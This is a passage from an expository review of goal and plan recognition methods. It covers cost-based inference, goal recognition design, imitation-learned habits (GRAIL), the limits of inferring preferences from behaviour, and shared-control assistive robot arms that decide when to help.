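where π is a plan for G. Their method uses only the cheapest plan on each side. If a goal has four equally cheap plans and one of them fits the observations, the likelihood should be a quarter, but the formula gives a half. They consider the approximation reasonable when cheap plans are much more likely than expensive ones and there is a single best plan of each kind, or the best plans of the two kinds differ in cost. On an open grid, where many routes tie, those conditions often fail.

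Baker and colleagues' model, which predicted people's judgements in the maze experiment, works move by move and doesn't depend on this shortcut. But it needs the value of every action in every situation for every goal, which quickly becomes too much to compute and store. It also needs a record of the moves so far with no gaps. The planner's approximation can handle larger problems and incomplete records, but it ignores how many routes there are.

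Both approaches need a description of the environment, which an expert usually has to write. Amado and colleagues review methods that try to do without one by learning from recorded behaviour or from a simulator. Those that learn from recorded behaviour often need many examples, and they assume that the people or machines in them acted optimally, or at least rationally. Researchers have also tried using language models to recognise goals, which removes the need for a hand-written description but raises different problems.

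### Following a walk as it happens

Vered distinguishes offline recognition, where the observer receives the whole record at once, from online recognition, where observations arrive one at a time and the aim is to identify the goal as early as possible. Ramírez and Geffner designed their method for the offline case. It solves two planning problems for each goal and must solve them all again whenever an action is added to the record. In the Noisy Walk, which has six goals and takes eleven moves before E becomes the most probable, that makes 132 planning problems.

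Much of this work is unnecessary because the observed part of the plan has already happened. Vered's method, Mirroring, uses the planner only to find the shortest way to each goal from the agent's current position. It joins this to the observed part and compares the combined length with that of an ideal plan from the original starting point. The goal with the smallest difference ranks highest. The ideal plans don't depend on the observations, so the planner needs to find them only once. The same walk then requires solving 72 planning problems, six at the beginning and six after each move.

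Mirroring also avoids a problem with continuous space. On a grid, a route that avoids the observed cells is clearly different from one that passes through them. In an open room, a walker could avoid the observed path by moving slightly to one side, barely lengthening the route. Ramírez and Geffner's second plan, the one that avoids the observed path, is therefore no longer a meaningful comparison, and Mirroring compares the observed behaviour with the best plan overall.

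Masters and Sardina recommend the same comparison for routes on a grid. They prove that it gives the same cost difference as the original formula except when every lowest-cost route to a goal contains the observations, as with M above. In that case it gives L, M and R equal probabilities of a third each. Ramírez and Geffner had considered this simpler comparison and rejected it for that reason. For navigation, the simpler comparison is the better choice, because the exception never occurred in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated problems, and the original formula took four to twelve times as long on maps of connected rooms.

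They then take the simplification a step further. The cost of the walk so far is the same whatever the goal is, so it cancels out when an observer compares two goals. If s is the start, n is the walker's current position and g is a goal, the observer can rank the goals by

$$c(n, g) - c(s, g)$$

with the lowest value first. This measures how much closer the walker has come to each goal. Someone who started 20 steps from the exit and 20 from the café, and is now 5 from the exit and 18 from the café, scores −15 for the exit and −2 for the café. If the entrances and destinations are known, an airport could calculate the rankings for every spot in the terminal before anyone arrives. Its security staff could then watch the places where a sensitive gate becomes the most probable destination, without following everyone from the door.

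Two people who came in by the same door and are standing on the same spot get the same ranking of goals, even if one walked straight there and the other paced about for ten minutes. Most human observers would treat them differently. The result is convenient, as Masters and Sardina say, but it also shows how little of a person's behaviour the cost-based methods use. It preserves only the order of the goals. In their tests on indirect routes, the probabilities matched those of the original formula in about a quarter to three-fifths of cases, depending on the map and the observations. A system that acts when a posterior passes 90% would therefore also need the costs of the observed path.

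Other researchers save time by looking for landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. If the only way into a vault is through one door, opening the door is a landmark for reaching the vault. A program can find the landmarks before the agent starts and rank goals by how many of their landmarks the agent has passed, without planning again at each step. Vered adds landmarks to Mirroring to drop unlikely goals, and reports that the combination is faster and substantially more accurate than earlier methods.

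### Changing the grid to reveal the goal sooner

No recogniser can separate two goals while the walker's behaviour fits both equally well. The only remaining option is to change the surroundings, which is the idea behind goal recognition design. *Goal Recognition Design* surveys the field that grew out of Keren, Gal and Karpas's 2014 proposal. The field's basic measure is still worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. This is a property of the place and the set of goals, so a designer can calculate it before anyone walks there.

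Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one to the domestic gates and one to the international gates. The hall can be drawn as a five-by-five grid, with S marking the entrance, D the domestic exit and I the international exit.

```
D  .  .  .  I
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

Passengers move one cell at a time, without diagonals, and take a shortest route. Each exit is six moves away, four up and two to the side. Only the shortest routes to D include a move left, and only those to I include a move right, so either move reveals the goal. Moves up are part of the shortest routes to both exits. The longest prefix that doesn't reveal the goal is therefore the four moves straight up the middle to the far wall, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

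Now suppose that the airport blocks one cell in the middle column. Passengers have to turn before they reach it.

| Blocked cell in the middle column | Worst-case distinctiveness | Shortest route to either exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Top row | 3 | 6 |
| Second row from the top | 2 | 6 |
| Third row from the top | 1 | 6 |
| Directly in front of the entrance | 0 | 6 |

An obstacle directly in front of the entrance, such as the fountain Keren and colleagues suggest, makes every passenger turn left or right on the first move. This reduces the measure from 4 to 0 without making anyone's route longer. They note that designers may insist on keeping routes as short as before, for the passengers' comfort. The same obstacle at the far end of the hall would let the observer be certain of a passenger's goal only one step earlier.

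The guarantee holds only for passengers who take a shortest route. A passenger going to D can hide her destination if she is willing to make ten moves instead of six. She turns right at the fountain, takes a shortest route to I, and then crosses the hall to D. For the first six moves, she looks exactly like an international passenger. The fountain doesn't prevent this, and Keren and colleagues say that the best design against her would need a longer barrier. People who value their privacy can use the same calculation to find the route that keeps their destination ambiguous for longest.

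Chance also weakens the guarantee. If an agent reaches its intended cell only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in a neighbouring one, a move to the right may be an accident. In 2017, Wayllace and colleagues extended the measure to such cases by using the expected cost an agent incurs before its goal becomes clear. They also proposed a version that weights each goal by its prior probability. If nearly everyone in a hall is taking a domestic flight, this version gives less weight to a long ambiguous route that only the few international passengers take. The worst-case measure counts that route in full, so it suits an airport worried about a single intruder better than one that wants to direct most passengers to the right gate.

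## A walker who prefers the park: people who do not take the best route

A planner-based observer can infer the wrong goal even when the walker always takes one of the fastest routes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or her workplace to the southeast. She can reach the grocery equally quickly by going east and then north or north and then east. She nearly always goes north first, because that way leads through a park, but one day she sets off east.

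Her first steps east don't help an observer who assumes only that people take a best route, because a best route to either the grocery or her workplace can begin by going east. But an observer who knows her habit will infer she is going to work. Suppose only one in twenty of her grocery trips has begun eastwards, compared with half of her trips to work. With equal priors, starting east makes the workplace about 91% likely.

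Adjusting β, the parameter for how strongly cost affects people's choices, would not help, because noisy rationality gives two routes of equal cost the same probability at every value of β. The observer needs information about this walker that isn't on the map.

### Inverse planning and changes of mind

A planner works from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Baker and colleagues propose that people understand one another by doing the reverse, which they call inverse planning. An observer imagines how someone with each possible goal would probably act, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed actions.

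To find out what people assume about those they watch, the maze experiment compared four models. Participants watched 99 short films, which they believed showed aliens moving towards marked places. When each film paused, they rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Three of the models assumed that the alien was a noisily rational planner but differed in what they assumed about its goals. The fourth was a rule of thumb that considered only the latest move.

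In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw each path up to its last pause and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. The method used to calculate these correlations guards against favouring a model just because it is more flexible.

| What the model assumes | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier moment |
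|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, because in most of the films the object an alien had just moved towards was also the one its whole path suggested. The two models' predictions differed most in films where the wall had a gap but the alien went round it. By the tenth step, the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, so under the rule of thumb the two were about equally likely. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B could have used the gap.

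If the alien then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it gave the earlier detour as much weight as the latest step. People seem to take the whole path into account but let strong new evidence override the earlier steps, as the model with changeable goals does.

The fixed-goal model can only explain an odd path as noise, so it fitted people's ratings best with a β of 0.5, while the model with changeable goals fitted them best with a β of 2.

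The large differences in the second experiment are weaker evidence than they appear. A model with one fixed goal must produce the same answer for every moment of a path, so it was bound to do badly once people's answers varied. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the task may have encouraged people to think of changing goals.

None of the four models represents the walker's habit. The third could explain a trip through the park as a stop on the way, but it doesn't make that stop more likely on grocery trips than on others. Under that model, her failure to head for the park therefore isn't evidence against the grocery.

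### People who plan only part of the way

These models allow for mistakes in choosing an action, but they assume that the person has fully evaluated every option. People often act before they have done that. Someone may drive to a shop, find she has left her wallet at home, and go back for it. She drove efficiently both ways but made a mistake in her plan.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan this way. The simulated agent searches for a plan but stops after examining a limited number of situations. It then carries out the steps leading to the most promising situation it has found, and searches again from there. The limit varies at random between searches and averages 38 situations with the settings in the main experiments.

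They tested the idea on mazes containing three coloured gems, with keys that each open one door and then disappear. In one maze, an agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key and uses it to open a door that brings it nearer to the gem. It needed two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A longer search would have revealed this, but the agent stopped searching when opening the door still looked like progress.

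The planner-based method described earlier would give the blue gem zero likelihood at this point, because no plan that includes the observed actions can still reach it. Under the limited-search model, someone who wanted the blue gem might open the wrong door. The observer stops considering the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and settles on the blue gem when the agent opens the wrong door. Like the toddlers who saw only failed attempts, it infers the intended result without ever seeing it.

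The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each observation, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent has gone beyond the end of it or done something unexpected. This saves a lot of computation, because the observer never has to solve the whole maze for every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the limited-search model's results with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed noisy rationality in each action. In one path, an agent sets off with one key and then goes back for another, which it needs for the blue gem. When the agent turned back, people changed their guess to the blue gem, and the model's estimate changed in the same way. The noisy-rationality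 method still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treated each backward step as another small slip.

This was a pilot study with only eight participants, and the accuracy results are mixed. After a quarter of a path through the gem mazes, the limited-search method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the noisy-rationality method. After three-quarters, the figures were 74% and 80% respectively. In a larger problem about attacks on computer servers, the noisy-rationality method did better throughout, but the researchers had used the full paths to prepare it, an advantage no real observer would have.

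The inefficient paths in this comparison also came from the limited-search model that the observer used to interpret them. A harder test used paths made by five people. Three-quarters of the way through each path, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in a word-building task with five candidate goals. It did worse with very short-sighted agents. When their searches covered only 8 situations on average, its accuracy in the gem mazes fell to 53%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three gems.

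Planning only a short way ahead doesn't explain why the walker goes through the park, though. She knows both ways to the grocery, and planning further ahead would give her no reason to change her route.

### Learning the habit from earlier walks

Elhadad and colleagues' method, GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning), learns the walker's behaviour from past trips instead of deriving it from her goal. It uses a separate set of demonstrations for each candidate goal, such as walks to the grocery or walks to work, and trains a policy on each set by imitation learning. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The grocery policy learns to start north because the walker starts north on her trips to the grocery.

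When a new walk begins, each policy predicts what the walker would do in every situation observed so far. GRAIL scores goal g by how closely these predictions match what she did:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here s_t is her situation at step t, a_t is her action, π_g(s_t) is the action predicted by the policy for g, and T is the number of steps observed. The best possible score is zero, and GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. It doesn't need to run a planner while she walks, so it can keep up with her.

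The score ranks the goals, but it doesn't give their posterior probabilities or include a prior. If the walker goes to work five days a week and shops once, GRAIL doesn't take that into account. A system that should act only above 90% confidence also can't use the score as it stands. Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilities as future work.

They trained the policies in three ways. The simplest was behavioural cloning. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second program alongside the imitator to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the imitator improves until the two behaviours are hard to tell apart. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is similar but also infers a reward. GAIL and AIRL must practise in the environment during training, whereas cloning needs only the recordings.

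### How well GRAIL recognises goals

The first test turned the park example into a small grid with two goals, one to the northeast and one to the southeast. The simulated walker always went north first to reach the northeast goal and east first to reach the southeast one. After seeing 20% to 40% of a walk, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly. The comparison method, GRAQL, learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error. It scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, which penalises both missed goals and false identifications and has a maximum of 1.

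This illustrates the idea well but is an easy test for GRAIL, since the two habits differ from the first move. The assumption of efficiency also does not fully explain GRAQL's poor result. A walk that begins north is inefficient for the southern goal, so an observer with accurate costs would identify its goal correctly. Only the walks that begin east should be ambiguous, and an observer who guessed on those would still be right about three-quarters of the time overall. GRAQL's training concentrated on the routes that begin east, so it may not have learned accurate costs for those that begin north.

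In a harder test, the walker took efficient routes but made needless turns on the spot, which cancelled out before each move. The table gives F1 scores for efficient routes with and without these turns, with six candidate goals.

| Behaviour and share of the walk seen | GRAQL | GRAIL with cloning | GRAIL with GAIL | GRAIL with AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
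| Needless turns, 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Needless turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Efficient, 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Efficient, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

When the walker makes needless turns, all three versions of GRAIL do better than GRAQL. But with 10% of the walk visible, they are still wrong roughly half the time or more, so learning someone's habits does not remove the ambiguity of a short prefix. GRAIL's advantage also depends on the number of goals. With two goals and the same 10% visible, GRAQL scored 0.83, the cloning version of GRAIL scored 0.80, and the other two versions scored below 0.6.

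GRAQL's score at 30% falls from 0.87 to 0.57 when the walker adds the turns, even though her route is the same. Deleting the turns that cancel out would presumably recover most of that loss without any demonstrations. GRAIL's advantage is that nobody has to notice the quirk and write a rule for it.

These results come from very little data. For each goal on the grid, Elhadad and colleagues made ten walks, seven for training and three for testing. The 95% confidence intervals are wide even after averaging over ten runs. At 30%, they are 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and 0.71 to 0.96 for cloning. A test with a simulated robot arm used 50 test movements for each of four goals. When only the first 2% of each movement was visible and the arm's actions were noisy, GRAIL's F1 was up to about 0.4 higher than that of another method based on learned efficient behaviour.

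All the demonstrations were synthetic, and the test walks had the same quirks as the training walks. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if the walker changed her habits, or if the observer had learned from someone else's walks. They also don't compare GRAIL with a method that models limited planning, although Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge such methods in the conference version of the paper. That version describes the tests as "controlled, closed-set goal environments", meaning the true goal is always on the list.

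GRAIL also needs demonstrations that someone has already sorted by goal. This may be easy for completed walks, since the destination usually shows what the walker wanted, but it is harder for failed attempts. If she sets out for the grocery, finds the road closed and goes to a café instead, a program that labels walks by where they end will label this one "café". The agent that used the wrong key never reaches a gem, so its path can't be labelled by where it ends.

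### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

Elhadad and colleagues describe the walker's habit as a bias, but she may simply like the park, in which case she is already taking the best route for her. The distinction makes no difference to predicting her destination, but it would matter to someone trying to help her. She might be glad to hear about a new, shorter road to the grocery if she uses the park only out of habit, but directions to it would be a nuisance if she enjoys the park.

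More observation might seem to be the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone can't settle such questions, however much of it there is. They divide a person into a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the result, so

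$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows the walker's policy π perfectly can predict what she will do in every situation, but still has to work out her reward function R. Her behaviour alone doesn't determine R, because for any reward function there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that produces π. For example, one planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Another way to get the same behaviour is to reverse both parts. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

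$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always pursues it in the worst possible way. The walker's trips to the grocery therefore fit both descriptions.

| What she wants | How she turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| Groceries and a walk in the park | Chooses well |
| Groceries | Chooses well, but takes the park route out of habit |
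| To avoid both groceries and parks | Always makes the choice that serves this worst |
| Nothing | Walks this way regardless |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Takes whichever move is most rewarding at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By that measure, the third row is about as simple as the first, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, therefore gives little reason to prefer the first row to the third, although most people would dismiss the last three rows as absurd.

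The accounts in the last two rows may even be simpler than a sensible one, because they need only a description of her behaviour plus a short instruction. A sensible account of a real person also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It would have to include, for example, that people's willingness to pay for goods shifts after they see an irrelevant number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

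The argument about reversal is a proof, provided that reversal adds little to the length of a program in the chosen language. The claim that sensible accounts are more complicated is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The measure of complexity also depends on the choice of language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but that would only build the preferred answer into the language.

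### Replies to the impossibility result

One possible objection is that real observers never know a person's whole policy and need explanations that predict what she will do next. The last two rows of the table cannot do this, because they only record what she does, while an account of what she wants can predict her behaviour in a new town. This is a good reason to reject those two rows, but not the reversed account, which makes the same predictions as the sensible one everywhere.

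Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that no amount of observation could establish. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Noisy rationality contains one of these assumptions. In its formula, the probability of a plan depends on β multiplied by cost. Reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour whether β is positive. Researchers assume that it is, which means that people tend to seek what they want. This assumption rules out the reversed account, and it is hard to imagine a useful assistant that doesn't make it.

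It doesn't settle whether the walker likes the park, however. Settling that requires a more detailed assumption about how she plans, and some researchers have tried to supply one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people search for a limited time, which lets an observer treat the agent stuck behind the wrong door as someone who wanted the blue gem and failed to get it. Without such an assumption, the observer can't rule out that the agent wanted to get stuck. Evans and colleagues, in work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as looking only a short way ahead.

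A more flexible approach is to learn the planner as well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that first assumes noisy rationality, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. They call it "a promising first try". The starting assumption still matters because it determines which of the many explanations that fit the program is likely to find.

An observer could also ask the walker whether she likes the park. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on people's own accounts of their rationality, which can change with even the order of the questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete description of her preferences, but a much smaller one for an assistant choosing between two roads. The assistant still has to assume that her answer reflects what she wants, which is another normative assumption, though a mild one.

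### Whether GRAIL escapes the problem

GRAIL avoids the problem by learning only the behaviour that goes with each goal, without separating the agent's wants from its habits. The version based on AIRL infers a reward during training, but uses only the policy to recognise a goal.

GRAIL gets its goals from the labels on the demonstrations. If someone renamed the set of grocery walks "trying to avoid the grocery, and failing", the policies and scores would stay the same, and GRAIL would output the new name with the same accuracy. Nobody could tell from the walks that the label was wrong. The person who sorted the demonstrations had already assumed that people who keep arriving at a grocery usually meant to go there.

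That assumption is reasonable for predicting where the walker is going, and GRAIL needs little more. A navigation app could use GRAIL's prediction to warn her that the grocery is closed today. To decide whether to send her down the new road, the app would also need information about why she goes through the park, which GRAIL's policies don't contain.

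## A robot arm that must decide when to help

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a program move the same robot arm. The person pushes a joystick, the program infers from the pushes which object the person wants, and the arm carries out a combination of the two commands. Because both are moving the arm, the person can't ignore a wrong guess as easily as a walker can ignore a navigation app that has misjudged where she is going.

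People need the help because these arms are hard to steer. A robot's hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but a typical joystick controls only two of these six motions at a time. The user presses a button to switch pairs, so reaching for a cup takes a series of separate adjustments. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, cite interviews in which people who own assistive arms said they generally didn't try to eat with them, because it took too much effort.

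Most systems guess which object the person wants instead of asking at the start, because many goals, such as exactly where to set down a glass, are hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that explicit instructions make collaboration less effective. The designers of these systems therefore have to decide how sure the program should be before it helps.

### Watching people use a spreadsheet

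Designers of office software faced the same decision in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a Microsoft program that inferred what an Excel user was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. It used a Bayesian network to weigh evidence such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action and pausing after a burst of activity. A pause raised the estimated probability that the user needed help, but the network also included the possibility that they were distracted. Older evidence counted for less, because the user might have moved on to another goal.

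The researchers first had human experts do the task to find out how hard it was. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room, who didn't know what the tasks were, watched their screens and typed advice. The experts could work out the volunteers' goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they were confused for a while before they understood.

Wrong advice misled both the volunteers and the experts. The volunteers knew that the help system was experimental, but they still took its advice seriously and often began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the volunteers' goal correctly, and gave more advice along the same lines.

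Keyhole recognition usually assumes that the observer does not affect what the person does. This assumption fails once the observer starts to help, because the person's next action may be a response to the help. With practice, the experts learned to offer advice less readily, to begin it with "if you are trying to do x", and to break it into small steps.

Microsoft released the Office Assistant, a product derived from this research, in January 1997 and dropped it from Office 2007. According to Microsoft's page for *The Lumiere Project*, only some of the Assistant's components were based on the prototypes, so its removal is weak evidence against the Bayesian approach.

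### A threshold for acting

In a 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out how sure a program should be before it acts for the user. His example, LookOut, reads an email when the user opens it and estimates the probability that the user will want to schedule a meeting. It can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or leave the user alone.

There are four possible outcomes, each with a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is for the user.

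| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| Program does nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

Let B be the benefit of helping when the user has the goal, and L the loss from helping when the user does not. Each is a difference between the two entries in a column:

$$B = u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G), \qquad L = u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)$$

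If p is the probability that the user has the goal, acting gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Acting is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good (B = 1, L = 4), the threshold is 80%. If the harm is nineteen times the benefit, the threshold is 95%. Giving the person a chance to veto the action before it does any harm lowers both L and the threshold.

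The rule is only as reliable as the posterior it uses. In the corridor example, the sceptical observer who overestimated β would have passed an 80% threshold after three turns and acted on a guess that was probably wrong.

LookOut can also ask. Suppose that the user always answers truthfully and that being interrupted by a question is a loss of c to them. Asking is worth pB − c on average. This is better than doing nothing when p is above c/B, and better than acting without asking when p is below 1 − c/L. With B = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.2, the program should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act above 95%. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 80% to 95%, because the program can now avoid a mistake with only a small interruption.

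A designer can also reduce the trouble that mistakes cause. When LookOut can't determine which day an email refers to, it opens the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz recommends this approach generally, because doing less but doing it correctly saves the user from undoing mistakes.

### What it costs to wait

Many shared-control systems predict a single goal and help only when their confidence in it passes a threshold. Javdani and colleagues call this approach predict-then-act. They compared their own method with a well-known predict-then-act system that blends the person's command with the program's, giving the program more weight as its confidence rises.

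Three bites of food lay on a plate, and the user steered a fork held by a commercially available assistive arm until it was above the bite they wanted. The arm then speared the bite and served it. On average, the predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold, and it helped only 31% of the time. With Javdani and colleagues' own method, the whole steering task took 18.5 seconds on average.

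The help also came too late to be much use. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning and required switching between joystick modes. Users had usually done it by the time the system was confident enough to help. One participant commented, "Most of the hard work was done by me."

These figures partly reflect how that system measured confidence. It used the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target, so it offered no help until the hand was close to one. A system that used the posterior might have started helping sooner. But every bite required the same turn of the fork, so even a perfect observer would have learned little from it about which bite the user wanted.

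### Helping before the goal is clear

The fork had to point downwards whichever bite the user wanted, so the program could have turned it without knowing the goal. Javdani and colleagues' method looks for movements like this. For each candidate goal g and each possible movement a, it calculates Q_g(a), the cost of making the movement and then finishing the task in the best way if g is the goal. It chooses the movement with the lowest average cost, weighting each goal by its posterior probability:

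$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid O)\, Q_g(a)$$

Suppose an arm is some way from two cups, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. The table gives the cost of three movements. The last three columns show the average cost when the probability that the user wants the left cup is 50%, 70% or 90%.

| Movement | Left cup wanted | Right cup wanted | 50% left | 70% left | 90% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
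| Forward | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Left | 8 | 13 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Stand still | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the left cup is the goal, moving left has an average cost of 8p + 13(1 − p), or 13 − 5p. This is below 9, the cost of moving forward, when p is above 80%. Horvitz's rule gives the same threshold, because moving left instead of forward lowers the cost by 1 if the guess is right and raises it by 4 if it is wrong.

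A predict-then-act robot with an 80% threshold would stand still until it reached 80%, although moving forward would help with either cup. Even if standing still were the only alternative to moving left, 80% would be too cautious. Moving left would save 2 if the guess was correct and lose 3 if it was wrong, so the robot should commit at 60%. When a movement helps with both goals, it is worth waiting longer before committing to one.

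The real arm changes plans gradually. It recalculates 50 times a second and, when far from every object, moves towards all of them in proportion to their probabilities.

To guard against the mistake the spreadsheet experts made, the program updates the posterior using only the joystick commands. If it also treated the arm's motion as evidence of what the user wanted, it would steer towards the goal it rated most likely and then rate that goal even higher because the arm was going there. Using only the commands removes the most direct form of the problem, but people's commands also depend on what the arm is doing. The model assumes that users ignore the help, although in the recordings they did not. One participant let the arm do most of the moving and pushed the joystick only to correct it, while another often pushed against it.

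### What users preferred

Javdani and colleagues tested the method in three studies. In the third, the person and the robot worked side by side instead of sharing control of an arm. The robot stamped four boxes while the person tied ribbons round them, and it had to avoid the box the person was about to use.

| Task | Participants analysed | Compared with predict-then-act | What participants preferred |
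|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up one of three objects | 10 | Faster, with less use of the joystick | Leaned towards predict-then-act, but not significantly |
| Spearing one of three bites of food | 22 | More successful and faster, with less use of the joystick | The new method |
| Wrapping gifts beside a robot | 26 | No collisions, but slower overall | No significant difference |

In the first study, people finished sooner with the new method and noticed that they had, but they felt less in control. One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." All ten had experience with robots, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their reaction.

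Javdani and colleagues suggest that the preferences differed partly because of when the help was needed. The first task needed little turning of the hand, and the program did all of it. Users only had to steer the hand close to the object, and by then the predict-then-act system was confident enough to turn the hand for them. In the feeding task, users usually had to turn the fork themselves before that system was confident enough to help. People seem more willing to give up control of a tedious step than of one they can easily do themselves.

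The feeding study also included a fully automatic mode, in which the program chose the bite. This was the fastest mode, but users complained that they couldn't choose. One said that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, users ranked unaided steering above both full automation and predict-then-act, though not by a significant margin. All the participants were able-bodied, and people who depend on such an arm every day might value saved effort more.

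In the gift-wrapping study, the predict-then-act robot chose a box once its prediction reached 50% confidence and did not reconsider. In 8 of 26 trials, its hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's, which counted as a collision. The new method kept updating its prediction and had no collisions, but it took 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 for the predict-then-act robot. Participants gave lower ratings when there had been a collision, whichever method the robot was using.

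### Assuming the answer will arrive

Finding the best movement under uncertainty is too slow for a moving arm, because the program would have to consider everything it might learn at each later step and how it would use that information. Javdani and colleagues instead use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the program will know the goal for certain after its next movement.

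The assumption is optimistic, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true one. The assumption also means the method gives no value to gathering information. Suppose the arm in the example could stop and ask which cup the user wants, and that asking took as long as one movement. The method would give asking a cost of 10, the same as standing still without asking, because it assumes the goal will be known after one step either way. Moving forward costs 9, so the arm would never ask.

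Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in shared control, because the user steers continuously and reveals the goal without being asked. An arm that tried to gather information would move to wherever the user's commands would best distinguish the goals, which might not be where the user wanted to go. They also cite earlier work in which people found it frustrating to be treated as a source of answers.

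Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, prove that this defence works for a noisily rational user who can make any movement the robot can. The worse the consequences of a wrong movement, the more likely such a user is to make the right one and so reveal the goal. The expected loss from misdirected help shrinks towards zero as the stakes rise, provided that the worst possible loss doesn't grow exponentially faster than the smallest.

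A joystick with modes breaks the second condition. Suppose the robot's best path to a cup is diagonal, forward and to the left. A user who can push along only one axis at a time might sensibly go forward first. She would do the same if she wanted the cup on the right, so the robot can't tell from her command which cup she wants, although it could already be moving sideways if it knew. She is acting rationally, but the controls prevent her from showing what she wants.

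The method has another weakness when the program is confident but slightly wrong. In the feeding task, the camera sometimes misjudged a bite's position slightly. Users tried to correct the fork, but the arm kept pulling it back to the wrong spot because the model could not represent a goal that wasn't on its list of targets. Some other robots are designed to detect when none of their candidate goals fits.

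### Using the eyes as an earlier clue

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so a robot that tracks their eyes might learn the goal before it can infer it from their joystick movements. Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people who steered a laboratory robot from home over a video link. The robot's hand started midway between two cups with handles at different angles. Users tended to move the hand forward and tilt it first, which they had to do for either cup.

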